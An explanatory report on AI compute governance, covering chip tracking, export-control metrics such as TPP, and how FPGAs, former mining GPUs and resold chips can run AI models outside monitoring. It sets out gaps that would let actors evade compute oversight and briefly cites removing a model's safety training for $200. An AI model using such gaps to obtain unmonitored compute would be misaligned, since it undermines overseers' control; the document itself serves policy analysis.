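# Reconfigurable and Repurposed Hardware as Unmonitored Compute for AI

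## What is compute monitoring, and what falls outside it?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Compute monitoring means tracking who owns the chips that supply it, where they are and, in more ambitious proposals, what work they are doing. Governments already do some of this. US export controls restrict who may buy the most powerful AI chips, and several proposed international agreements would have inspectors count chips much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Nearly all of these measures focus on new, high-end processors in large data centers. Chips in gaming computers and disused cryptocurrency mines, or resold on second-hand markets, can also do AI work, but overseers know far less about them.

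### Training, inference and the chips behind them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training uses data to set those parameters. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist largely of multiplying and adding, so developers measure the total work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s).

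Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) may take 10,000 or even 100,000 processors to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. An overseer who watches large clusters therefore has a fair chance of noticing training but is unlikely to notice every running copy of a model that has already spread.

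Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many small calculations at once. Engineers first developed them to draw images, and researchers began using them for neural networks around 2010. Manufacturers now sell data-center GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, alongside consumer GPUs for gaming and personal computers. The two differ in arithmetic speed, but data-center GPUs also generally have larger, faster memory and faster links between chips. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, matters because a chip must fetch a model's parameters before it can multiply them, so slow memory delays the calculation. The links between chips, called interconnect, matter because chips training one model must keep exchanging results.

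### Why oversight starts with the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the founding statement of the case for overseeing AI through its hardware. It argues that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms can make it.

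Large AI data centers are detectable because of their scale. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon had recently announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage or cooling. The biggest AI data center now known to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware and models, is far larger, with about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a cost of about $35 billion. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a determined builder might still hide a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, though nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote.

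They call chips excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and because a chip busy with one job cannot do a second at the same time. Published data and algorithms have neither feature, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost. They give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are also easy to quantify. An inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but there is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.

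Most tracking proposals rely on the concentration of the AI chip supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90%. Chip design is less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia over 90% of the market for data-center GPUs, while a later count by Epoch AI, which includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing capacity at a little over 60%. High prices also limit who can buy these chips in large numbers. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation for $100 billion, which Epoch AI used to calculate an average price of about $25,000. At that price, ten thousand GPUs would cost $250 million,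 excluding servers and cables.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if inspectors can locate and account for nearly all AI chips, and can verify that those chips are doing something harmless, governments can be confident that nobody is running a dangerous project in secret. That conclusion depends heavily on the count being nearly complete, and also on inspectors knowing which chips to count. The paper cautions that the types of compute usable for AI development could change.

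Present knowledge falls well short of that standard. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its list of more than 500 systems, compiled from public data, covers only 10–20% of existing capacity. Barnett observes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centers, which should make them easy to find. But counting them still requires owners to disclose what they have or an intelligence agency to find out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical means of checking them.

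### Measuring a chip

Any rule about powerful chips needs a measure of power. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The Bureau (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Datasheets conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2, so a datasheet's figure for operations per second already includes that factor.

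The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip supports several precisions, its highest TPP counts.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format FP16, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only dense calculations, which don't skip zeros. The dense rate is half as high, about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 = 15,824.

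Compute can also be measured in H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 is therefore equal to about 0.3 of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* instead normalizes by 8-bit operations and rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion per second, which multiplied by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The small difference is due to rounding.

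Training the largest AI models requires many chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips never reach their theoretical peak performance in practice, and Sastry and colleagues assume 30% of it in one of their cost estimates. At that rate, a single H100 would need roughly 53,000 years to do the work, and 100,000 of them would need a little over six months.

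TPP leaves out memory bandwidth and interconnect. Scher and colleagues accept that other characteristics matter for training but judge them less important than operations per second. That simplification is reasonable for chips similar to an H100, but less reliable for hardware designed for something else, which may combine fast calculation with slow memory or poor links to other chips. A hundred H100-equivalents of such hardware could do considerably less on a shared job than a hundred H100s.

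### Where the line around AI chips runs

Sastry and colleagues recommend governing industrial-scale AI compute and, as far as possible, leaving consumer hardware alone. They base this on their estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 (those made on manufacturing processes of 7 nanometers or finer) and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Monitoring ordinary computers would intrude on private life and burden the economy. It would also be much harder, because the supply chain for ordinary chips is far less concentrated.

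They also warn that consumer and AI hardware may become "less separable over time", and they know of no basic obstacle to training a model on many linked gaming GPUs. This would reduce performance, but perhaps not by enough to deter a motivated actor. They call compute "ungovernable" where controls on it would either fail or do unwarranted collateral damage, and they expect ungovernable compute to support more capable AI as the years pass. They think society should meanwhile use the more powerful compute it can govern to prepare defenses.

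Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's advanced chip wafers in 2025. That is about twelve times the share estimated for 2022, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier one counts individual chips, while the later one measures silicon wafers on a narrower set of processes, and AI chips are unusually large. The same four firms took more than 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that gives data-center GPUs their speed, and more than 90% of the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. This memory and packaging may therefore distinguish new data-center AI chips better than the processor does, but they are of little help with gaming cards, which normally use neither.

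Scher and colleagues conclude that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. In their draft treaty, the term "AI chips" can include hardware designed for other purposes if it can be repurposed effectively.

### Excluded hardware and lost hardware

Unmonitored compute is hardware that can do significant AI work but whose owner, location or use is unknown to overseers. It arises in two ways, which call for different remedies.

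Rule-writers deliberately exclude some hardware. For example, the BIS text of February 2025 does not apply its main AI-chip controls to a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centers and has a TPP below 4,800. Lawmakers could redraft the rule to cover such chips, but they would have to impose paperwork or inspections on many people who use them only for gaming.

The rules cover other hardware when the manufacturer sells it, but regulators lose track of it as it changes hands. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold and distributed. Few factories can make advanced chips, and Sastry and colleagues think it would be very difficult to set up a secret one. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records, in which case neither financial intelligence nor supply-chain data will reveal them. Unlike uranium, chips also give off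 no radiation for a detector at a port to pick up. Ansari criticizes export controls for assuming that someone can verify a chip's use and user after the sale, when the controls themselves provide no way of doing so. Redrafting a definition will not recover lost chips, so regulators would need inspections or better records of resale.

Even a small untracked share can be a large amount of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If overseers lost track of 1%, they would be missing 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. This comparison exaggerates the danger if the missing chips are scattered among hundreds of owners with no fast links between them. But Epoch AI's sales data leave out Nvidia's gaming GPUs, so the 15 million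 omits much of the hardware that falls outside monitoring.

How much unmonitored compute matters depends partly on how quickly the compute needed to train AI falls. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If either rate held steady, a training run that needs 10,000 GPUs today would need the equivalent of one after about eight years at a factor of 3, or a little over two years at a factor of 60. This simple extrapolation ignores memory, among other things, but it shows how uncertain the timing is. In Barnett's limiting case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU, and governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

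Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the same trend but are less pessimistic about the frontier. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable systems at any time will come from the few developers with the largest clusters, and regulators can watch those. The disagreement is about whether the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from reaching a fixed level of capability. If a fixed level is enough to cause a catastrophe, watching the largest clusters only delays the danger.

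Some risks already arise with very little hardware. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had released for download.

Four kinds of hardware account for most of the concern. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits an owner can reconfigure after manufacture. US controls name this type of chip, but those below the performance thresholds are excluded. Former cryptocurrency-mining equipment consists of graphics cards and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), whose circuits are fixed for one kind of task. Any of this equipment that can do AI work is mostly excluded, because manufacturers sold it for another purpose. Consumer GPUs are deliberately excluded, except for the most powerful, which come under separate licensing provisions. Resold and repaired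 data-center chips are the main case of lost hardware, because the rules covered them when new but there may be no record of where they went next.

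## How does a reconfigurable chip run a neural network, and how well?

An FPGA leaves the factory without a fixed task. Its owner loads a file that connects its parts into a particular circuit, and can later load another file to make a different one. Companies use FPGAs for jobs such as directing network traffic and financial computing, but the same chips can run neural networks. For a single user, an FPGA can generate text at about a third of the speed of a data-center GPU of similar age, and in some experiments it is faster than the GPU. It falls much further behind when one chip has to serve many users at once. Published experiments in training on FPGAs use models hundreds of times smaller than a modest chatbot.

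### The parts of the chip

The smallest working part is the lookup table (LUT), a tiny memory that stores an output for every combination of inputs. The chips in AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026) have LUTs with six inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, so every table has 2⁶ = 64 entries. A LUT can compute any logical function of its inputs, depending on how its entries are filled in. For example, a LUT that outputs 1 only when all six inputs are 1 has a 1 in one entry and a 0 in the other 63. Flip-flops beside the LUTs each hold one bit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Programmable routing, a dense grid of wires and switches, connects the LUTs and flip-flops.

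LUTs can multiply numbers, but this takes up a lot of space on the chip. So FPGAs also contain ready-made multipliers, called DSP engines because engineers first wanted them for digital signal processing. A Versal DSP engine multiplies a 27-bit number by a 24-bit number and can add the result to a running total. It can also switch to multiplying three pairs of 8-bit numbers at once, or one pair of floating-point numbers. Small blocks of memory sit among the LUTs and multipliers, so a circuit can read from thousands of these blocks in the same clock cycle.

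Some newer chips also have AI Engines. These are small processors with fixed ("hardened") circuits, each with its own memory and a unit that does many multiplications at once. Engineers program them in C or C++ instead of rewiring them. The largest Versal chips have 472 AI Engines, but AMD lists no Versal chip with both AI Engines and high-bandwidth memory. Generating text depends heavily on fast memory, so chips with AI Engines are less suited to large language models than the name "AI Engine" suggests.

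The Alveo V80, a server card that AMD sells for $9,495, has a large current FPGA. AMD's *Alveo V80 Data Center Accelerator Cards Data Sheet* (2024) lists 10,848 DSP engines, 2.6 million LUTs and 752 megabits (94 megabytes) of on-chip memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so its parameters must stream in from the card's 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

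### From a file to a circuit

An engineer describes the circuit in a hardware language or, using high-level synthesis, in a form of C++. Software then translates the description into LUTs, multipliers and memories, places each one on the chip, and finds a path for every wire. For a large chip this can take hours. The result is a configuration file, or bitstream, which sets the entries in the LUTs and the positions of the routing switches. On a Versal chip, a built-in controller loads the file from storage. It can also replace the circuit in one part of the chip, using a new file sent over a network or from the host computer.

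This flexibility lowers an FPGA's clock speed. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) describes a general trade-off in chips between performance and flexibility. In an FPGA, signals have to pass through switches as they cross the chip, and the slowest path limits the clock speed. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reached 250 MHz with a language-model circuit on the V80, and *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached 185 MHz on the Alveo U55C, an older card. The Nvidia GPUs in the two papers' comparisons run at 1,065 and 1,740 MHz.

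### Following one matrix multiplication

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers, called activations, by a grid of parameters, called weights. For each row of the grid, the circuit multiplies each weight by the matching activation and adds the products. If a row of weights is (2, 5, 1, 3) and the activations are (4, 1, 6, 2), the output is 8 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 25.

A simple FPGA circuit for this connects four multipliers to three adders. On the first tick of the clock, the multipliers produce 8, 5, 6 and 6. On the second, two adders add these in pairs to get 13 and 12, and on the third, the last adder produces 25. Flip-flops between the stages hold the intermediate results, so the multipliers can start on the next row while the adders process the current one. This arrangement, called a pipeline, delivers a finished output on every tick once it is full. Rows in real networks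 contain thousands of weights, so the circuit processes each row in pieces and keeps a running total.

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work for the South Korean company HyperAccel, built a full-scale version of this. Their circuit has 16 parallel lanes, which share a buffer that holds the activations. On each tick, every lane receives 1,024 bits of weights from the card's high-bandwidth memory. Those bits can carry 64 weights of 16 bits each, or four times as many weights of 4 bits each.

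Shorter numbers save multipliers too. Suppose a circuit has to multiply both 5 and 3 by 7. It can combine the 5 and the 3 into 5,003 and multiply once, using one multiplier instead of two. The answer, 35,021, contains both products, 35 and 21, with a zero between them. FPGA designers do the same in binary. Each multiplier on the U55C takes a 27-bit number and an 18-bit number, which leaves room for two products of a 4-bit weight and a 16-bit activation. This packing halved the number of multipliers each lane needs and added only 2% to its LUTs. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes two multipliers in the same design, so the same multipliers can process 4-bit weights four times as fast.

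Addition also needs less circuitry. A floating-point number consists of digits and an exponent that sets their scale, and a circuit has to shift numbers to a common scale before it can add them. This shifting takes 41% of the LUTs in a lane, more than any other step. For 4-bit weights, the circuit aligns activations in groups of four and adds each group's products before they reach the main aligner, so the main aligner doesn't have to be larger.

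Yang and colleagues found that rounding weights to 4 bits raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by between 1.2% and 10% depending on the model. Their shortcut for aligning activations added no more than another 0.7% on most of the models.

He and colleagues avoid most of the multiplication. They take numbers in pairs and replace each pair with the closest of a small set of representative pairs. The circuit can then look up the answer in a table that software has computed in advance. In one example, the activations (6, 3) become (6, 2), and the table gives their product with the weights (1, 3) as 12 instead of the exact 15. Errors like this partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, and additional training makes up for some of the rest, but the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, still fell from 33.1% to 30.8%. The method suits FPGAs because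 they have plenty of on-chip memory. The V80 has 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's A100, a data-center GPU from 2020.

### Two limits on speed

A chip's peak speed is the number of multipliers, times two (for the multiplication and the addition), times the clock rate. FPGA Developer's *Alveo V80*, a catalog entry, identifies the speed grade of the card's chip, for which AMD gives a maximum clock rate of 1,070 MHz. With three 8-bit multiplications per DSP engine, this gives:

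10,848 × 3 × 2 × 1.07 billion ≈ 70 trillion operations per second

AMD's *Versal HBM Series Product Brief* lists up to 75 trillion operations per second, which is the result of the same calculation at the fastest grade's 1,150 MHz. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion, 28 times as many as the V80. The gap is wider for floating-point numbers, where the brief lists 17.5 trillion and the H100 reaches 989 trillion at 16 bits, 57 times as many.

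Real circuits run far below the maximum clock rate. At the 250 MHz that He and colleagues achieved, the 8-bit peak drops to about 16 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of an H100's. But an engineer can build extra multipliers out of LUTs, which the formula leaves out. An FPGA therefore has no single peak speed, unlike a GPU. If one counts only the DSP engines at their full clock rate, the V80 has a TPP of about 560, roughly 3.5% of an H100's.

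That figure undersells the card for one important task. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip normally has to read all of the model's weights from memory. The memory therefore sets its own limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The V80's memory delivers 819 gigabytes per second, according to AMD. That limits an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, or 4 gigabytes in all, to about 205 tokens per second. The H100's memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes per second, so its limit is about 840 tokens per second. This is about four times the V80's limit, not 28 or 57 times.

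Arithmetic speed hardly limits performance here because each weight is used in only one multiplication and one addition per token. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, so 205 tokens per second would use around 3.3 trillion operations per second, or 5% of the V80's peak. The design by Yang and colleagues can do only about 1.5 trillion operations per second, which is enough to keep up with its memory.

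This changes when a chip serves several users together (batching). The chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's text, so memory reads stay the same while the arithmetic grows with each user. On these peak figures, the V80 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 21 users and 4,400 tokens per second in total. An H100 reaches its limit at about 150 users and 124,000 tokens per second, so its lead grows from a factor of 4 to 28. The calculation ignores each conversation's own memory needs, which lower both totals, but it explains why almost every favorable result for FPGAs comes from a batch of one.

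### Experiments with language models

Several recent experiments, including those by Yang and colleagues and by He and colleagues, compare an FPGA directly with a GPU. Two others are *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), which runs an experimental language model, and *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026), which speeds up linear attention, a way for a model to keep track of earlier text in a fixed-size summary. All the results below are for one user at a time.

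| Experiment | Work on the FPGA | GPU | Faster chip | GPU energy per token, relative to FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Six models of 1 to 20 billion parameters, 4-bit and 16-bit weights | A40 (2020), same weights | GPU, by 2.7 times on average | 1.75 times on average |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters, with lookup tables | A100 (2020), 4-bit weights | FPGA, by 1.1 times | 3 to 6 times, depending on the GPU's precision |
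| *SymbolicLight V2* | Model in integer arithmetic | RTX 5090, 32-bit floating point | FPGA, by 1.6 times | 9 times |
| *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* | Linear attention | H100 | FPGA, by 4.5 times | 10 times, from rated power |

The comparison by Yang and colleagues is the most careful of the four. They measured the power of both cards, repeated each run five times and gave the GPU well-optimized software that reads the same 4-bit weights. With Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, the U55C produced 36.8 tokens per second at 67 watts, while the A40 was 2.1 times as fast. Memory bandwidth limited the U55C to at most 68 tokens per second, because many of the model's weights stayed at 16 bits and each token required reading 6.7 gigabytes. The card reached 54% of that limit, partly because it also spent time on steps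 that read no weights, such as choosing the next token.

Neither chip has an obvious advantage from age. The A40 is an old GPU, but the U55C FPGA dates from 2021 and uses a coarser manufacturing process (16 nanometers against the A40's 8). The U55C's energy saving shrank as the text grew longer. With 16,000 tokens of context, the A40 used only 1.18 times as much energy as the U55C on average, and was 4.2 times as fast.

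The FPGA design by He and colleagues beat the A100 on a small model, but only narrowly once the GPU used 4-bit weights. Small models suit the FPGA because they leave much of a large GPU idle. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the A100 used its memory bandwidth only 0.6 times as well at 4 bits as at 8 bits. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the team projects that its design would run at 0.8 times the speed of the 4-bit A100. One author discloses a financial interest in AMD, which makes the V80, but the paper also reports that an A100 with modern software runs Llama 2 7B between 2 and 6.4 times as fast as the leading earlier FPGA designs, with similar or better energy efficiency.

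GPU software has improved, so older claims for FPGAs are now less convincing. The same team found that newer methods alone made the A100 2.4 times as fast on that model and 3.3 times as energy-efficient. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists a sixfold advantage in energy efficiency for FlightLLM, a well-known FPGA design from 2024, but that comparison was with Nvidia's V100S, which was already two generations old.

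The largest energy advantages in the table rest on weaker evidence. *SymbolicLight V2* compares an FPGA using integers with a GPU using 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the power sensors on the two devices had no common calibration. The GPU setting was the fastest recorded, not the one that used the least energy. In the linear-attention experiment, the energy figures are each card's maximum rated power multiplied by the time taken, but a GPU working on one small step for one user may draw much less than its maximum. The speed result from that experiment is more interesting because the H100 is a far stronger chip than the FPGA, but the experiment covers one kind of calculation, not a whole chatbot.

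Speeds also vary widely between designs for the same card, mostly because of how many bytes they read. *SwiftKV* (2026) reports 81.5 tokens per second for Llama 2 7B on a U55C, more than twice the speed that Yang and colleagues measured with a slightly larger model. Its design stores weights at 4 bits, so the card reads only about 3.5 gigabytes per token. The paper also reports a power draw of 33.8 watts, half of Yang's figure, but this is the sum of a normalized figure for the chip and an approximate one for its memory, while Yang and colleagues measured the whole card.

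Much cheaper hardware can run a model of this size if speed doesn't matter. *Pushing up to the Limit of Memory Bandwidth and Capacity Utilization* (2025) fits Llama 2 7B onto the KV260, a small development board with 4 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The weights occupy about 3.6 gigabytes and the memory delivers 19 gigabytes per second, so the board cannot exceed about 5 tokens per second. The design uses 85% of that bandwidth and generates text slowly, but fast enough for a person reading along.

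Long prompts are another weakness. A GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt together, because they are all available in advance, and needs to read the weights only once. The U55C design processes them one at a time, and each takes nearly as long as generating a token of output. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would take roughly 20 to 30 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt before it began to answer. This delay would be tolerable in a short chat but a serious handicap for an AI agent that has to read long documents or large amounts of code.

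The most capable open models are too big for any single card. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, comes with most of its weights at a little over 4 bits each, or about 1,500 gigabytes in total. Holding it would take at least 47 V80 cards, at a total list price of around $450,000, or 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Published work with several FPGAs is on a much smaller scale. The same survey describes DFX, a machine with four FPGA cards that ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 at about 120 tokens per second. *LoopLynx* (2025) reports that two FPGAs were 2.5 times as fast as an A100 and used less than half the energy, but the network between them was simulated. The V80 results in *FlexLLM* (2026) are likewise projections from an older card.

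FPGAs can plausibly run small and medium-sized models for individual users, and one card would be enough for a person or a small team. A public service with millions of users would need to process requests in batches, and GPUs are so much better at this that an operator would have little reason to choose FPGAs unless GPUs were unavailable.

### Why training lags behind

Training asks for more of everything that FPGAs lack. *TrainDeeploy* (2026), which concerns training on very small devices, sets out the arithmetic. When a model runs, each layer multiplies its weights W by its inputs X:

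Y = WX

During training, the computer compares the model's final output with the right answer and works out how much each number contributed to the error. If Δ stands for the error with respect to Y, this takes two more matrix multiplications for each layer:

error with respect to the inputs = WᵀΔ

error with respect to the weights = ΔXᵀ

The raised T means that the grid's rows and columns are swapped. The calculation for the weights needs X again, so the chip must store each layer's activations until it has worked back to that layer. Training also makes many tiny changes to the weights, which low-precision integers would round away, so it generally uses 16- or 32-bit floating-point numbers. On an FPGA, this gives up much of the saving that makes 4-bit inference attractive. It leaves the V80 57 times slower than an H100 at peak, as calculated above.

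Memory is just as tight. Adam, a standard method for updating weights, stores two extra numbers per weight. In *NeuronFabric* (2026), a proposed FPGA training design, the weights and these extra numbers take about 10 bytes per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 80 gigabytes, two and a half times the V80's high-bandwidth memory, before counting activations. NeuronFabric is designed for a model with only 334,000 parameters, small enough to fit entirely in on-chip memory. It has not yet been measured on an FPGA.

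*Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) is the best demonstration so far. It presents what the researchers say is the first FPGA accelerator for training transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained models of 37 to 94 megabytes in 32-bit precision on an Alveo U50, compressing the weights mathematically so that everything fitted in less than 30 megabytes of on-chip memory. Each pass through the data used as little as a quarter of the energy needed on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU from 2020. But at 4 bytes per parameter, the largest model had only about 23 million parameters, roughly 350 times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B. The training data, ATIS, was a small collection of questions about air travel.

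Nothing in this work suggests that FPGAs could train a frontier model. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over six months, would take about 5.7 million V80 cards, even if the cards worked together perfectly. Nobody could hide such a purchase, which would cost $54 billion at list price, compared with around $2.5 billion for the GPUs. The cards would draw more than a gigawatt, about as much as the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of.

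V80s would be worse than H100s for training spread across many chips, partly because their interconnect is much slower. A V80 has 800 gigabits per second of networking, or 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the direct links between H100s in the same server carry about 450 gigabytes per second each way. Software for spreading training across thousands of GPUs is also mature, whereas an FPGA team would have to build much of its own. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, lists limited on-chip memory, lower peak speed and rapidly changing training methods as reasons full training on FPGAs is uncommon. It describes a pragmatic division in which FPGAs do inference, and GPUs and similar chips do training.

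### Who can build such a circuit, and who uses one

Programming an FPGA is much harder than programming a GPU. *Beyond the GPU* (Urías Jiménez, 2025) calls it laborious and says it takes specialized expertise, though high-level tools are reducing how much is needed. A correct design can still fail because the software finds no workable path for its wires. When HyperAccel's engineers added support for 4-bit weights, the part of the circuit that handles steps such as normalization would not fit at full width, so they had to halve its width, which slowed some models down. Each attempt at a fix requires another long compilation, while a GPU programmer can usually test a change within minutes.

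New models can require further work on an FPGA. According to the survey of neural-network hardware, the chip loses much of its benefit when the host computer has to run operations that the circuit doesn't cover. But reconfiguring can also keep old hardware useful. The 4-bit format in the HyperAccel experiments became a standard in 2023, two years after the U55C came out, and a new bitstream gave the card direct support for it. The A40 has no circuits for the format, so software converts the weights as it reads them, but the GPU was still faster.

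The shortage of engineers limits who can create a good design more than who can use one. Yang and colleagues ran all six of their models with the same bitstream, because their circuit follows instructions that a compiler prepares for each model. Someone with the right card and a finished bitstream could therefore run a model that the design supports without designing any hardware. The code for the accelerator by He and colleagues is available online.

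The best-known commercial example is Microsoft's Project Brainwave, which used Intel FPGAs to run neural networks for Bing search and the Azure cloud. Microsoft's engineers built a general neural-network processor on the FPGAs, so users could run their models without designing hardware. Urías Jiménez reports that response times on Bing fell by more than a factor of ten, but compared with ordinary processors (CPUs), not GPUs. Brainwave predates today's large language models, but it shows that a company can run FPGAs for AI at data-center scale when quick responses to individual requests matter most.

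AMD no longer presents its largest FPGAs chiefly as AI processors. When the company announced a new generation in 2024, a product manager told Hertz (2024), in *AMD First to Release FPGA Devices With CXL 3.1 and PCIe Gen6*, that "the GPU is the workhorse" and that the FPGA is there to keep it supplied with data. The new chips can do some inference if necessary. AMD markets the V80 for genomics, scientific computing, network traffic, data analysis, finance and storage, and does not list AI among its uses. Counting every such card as AI hardware would therefore overstate how much AI work is being done. But a sales record that gives the buyer's purpose as storage or finance is also poor evidence of the card's current use, because He and colleagues ran a language model on the same product.

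## Which cryptocurrency-mining hardware can be reused for AI?

Most machines now mining Bitcoin use ASICs and cannot run an AI model. Graphics cards are more flexible. Between 7 and 24 million of them mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, until September 2022, and any that still work can run small models. Some miners also used FPGA boards or mining-only cards, which Nvidia built from graphics chips. Both can do some AI work. Several mining companies have since become large suppliers of AI computing, mostly using new chips.

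### Why a Bitcoin machine cannot run a neural network

Mining is a competition to guess a number. Cryptocurrencies record transactions in a chain of blocks, and whoever adds the next block earns a reward. To add a Bitcoin block, a miner combines the block's data with a trial number and applies SHA-256, a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit output. If the output is below a set threshold, the miner wins. Otherwise the miner changes the trial number and tries again. No shortcut is known, so profit depends on the number of guesses per second (the hash rate) and the price of electricity.

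A Bitcoin ASIC cannot be reused for AI. Its circuits are permanently wired to compute SHA-256, which shifts, combines and adds 32-bit numbers in a fixed order, and new software cannot rewire them. The chip has no multipliers for a neural network's weights and no memory to hold them. It takes in a block's data and reports only the trial numbers whose hashes pass a test. In *Ethereum Emissions*, McDonald (2021) describes these machines as capable of mining only Bitcoin and related coins.

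One speculative proposal for getting around this, from *Toward Thermodynamic Reservoir Computing* (Angulo de Lafuente, Veselov and Goodman, 2026), is to run Bitcoin chips at voltages close to failure and use the irregular timing of their results as a kind of analog computer. The researchers observed some irregularity, but they recorded fewer than 1,000 events at each voltage, and network delays could explain it. They don't claim to have built a working computer, and they note that mining companies moving into AI have all replaced ASICs with GPUs.

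Some manufacturers also made ASICs for Ethereum, which are equally useless for AI. De Vries (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*, thinks this may have discouraged buyers from choosing the most efficient model, the Jasminer X4, which came out less than a year before Ethereum mining ended.

### Why Ethereum's graphics cards can

Ethereum's hash function made memory the bottleneck because each guess required 64 reads from unpredictable places in a dataset of several gigabytes. *Close to the metal* explains that the best ASICs had less of an advantage over GPUs in memory access than in calculation, so GPU mining remained profitable on Ethereum long after it had died out on Bitcoin.

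Each read fetches 128 bytes, so a guess needs 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes, and memory sets a limit:

maximum guesses per second = memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

Each guess in Ethereum mining reads 8,192 bytes from memory, so memory bandwidth limits mining speed. The CMP 170HX, the fastest of Nvidia's mining-only cards, has a bandwidth of 1,493 gigabytes per second, which allows about 182 million guesses per second, and its rated speed is 164 million. Bandwidth also limits text generation for one user, because the card must read the model's weights for each token. A card that was good at mining Ethereum should therefore also be reasonably good at generating text, if the model fits in its memory.

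Many AI models are too large for the memory of a common mining card. McDonald cites November 2021 statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing mining computers. The 8-gigabyte RTX 3070 made up 17% of the Nvidia cards, and the 8-gigabyte Radeon RX 580 made up 33% of the AMD cards. Eight gigabytes is enough for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, but Kimi K3, at about 1,500 gigabytes, would need at least 188 such cards.

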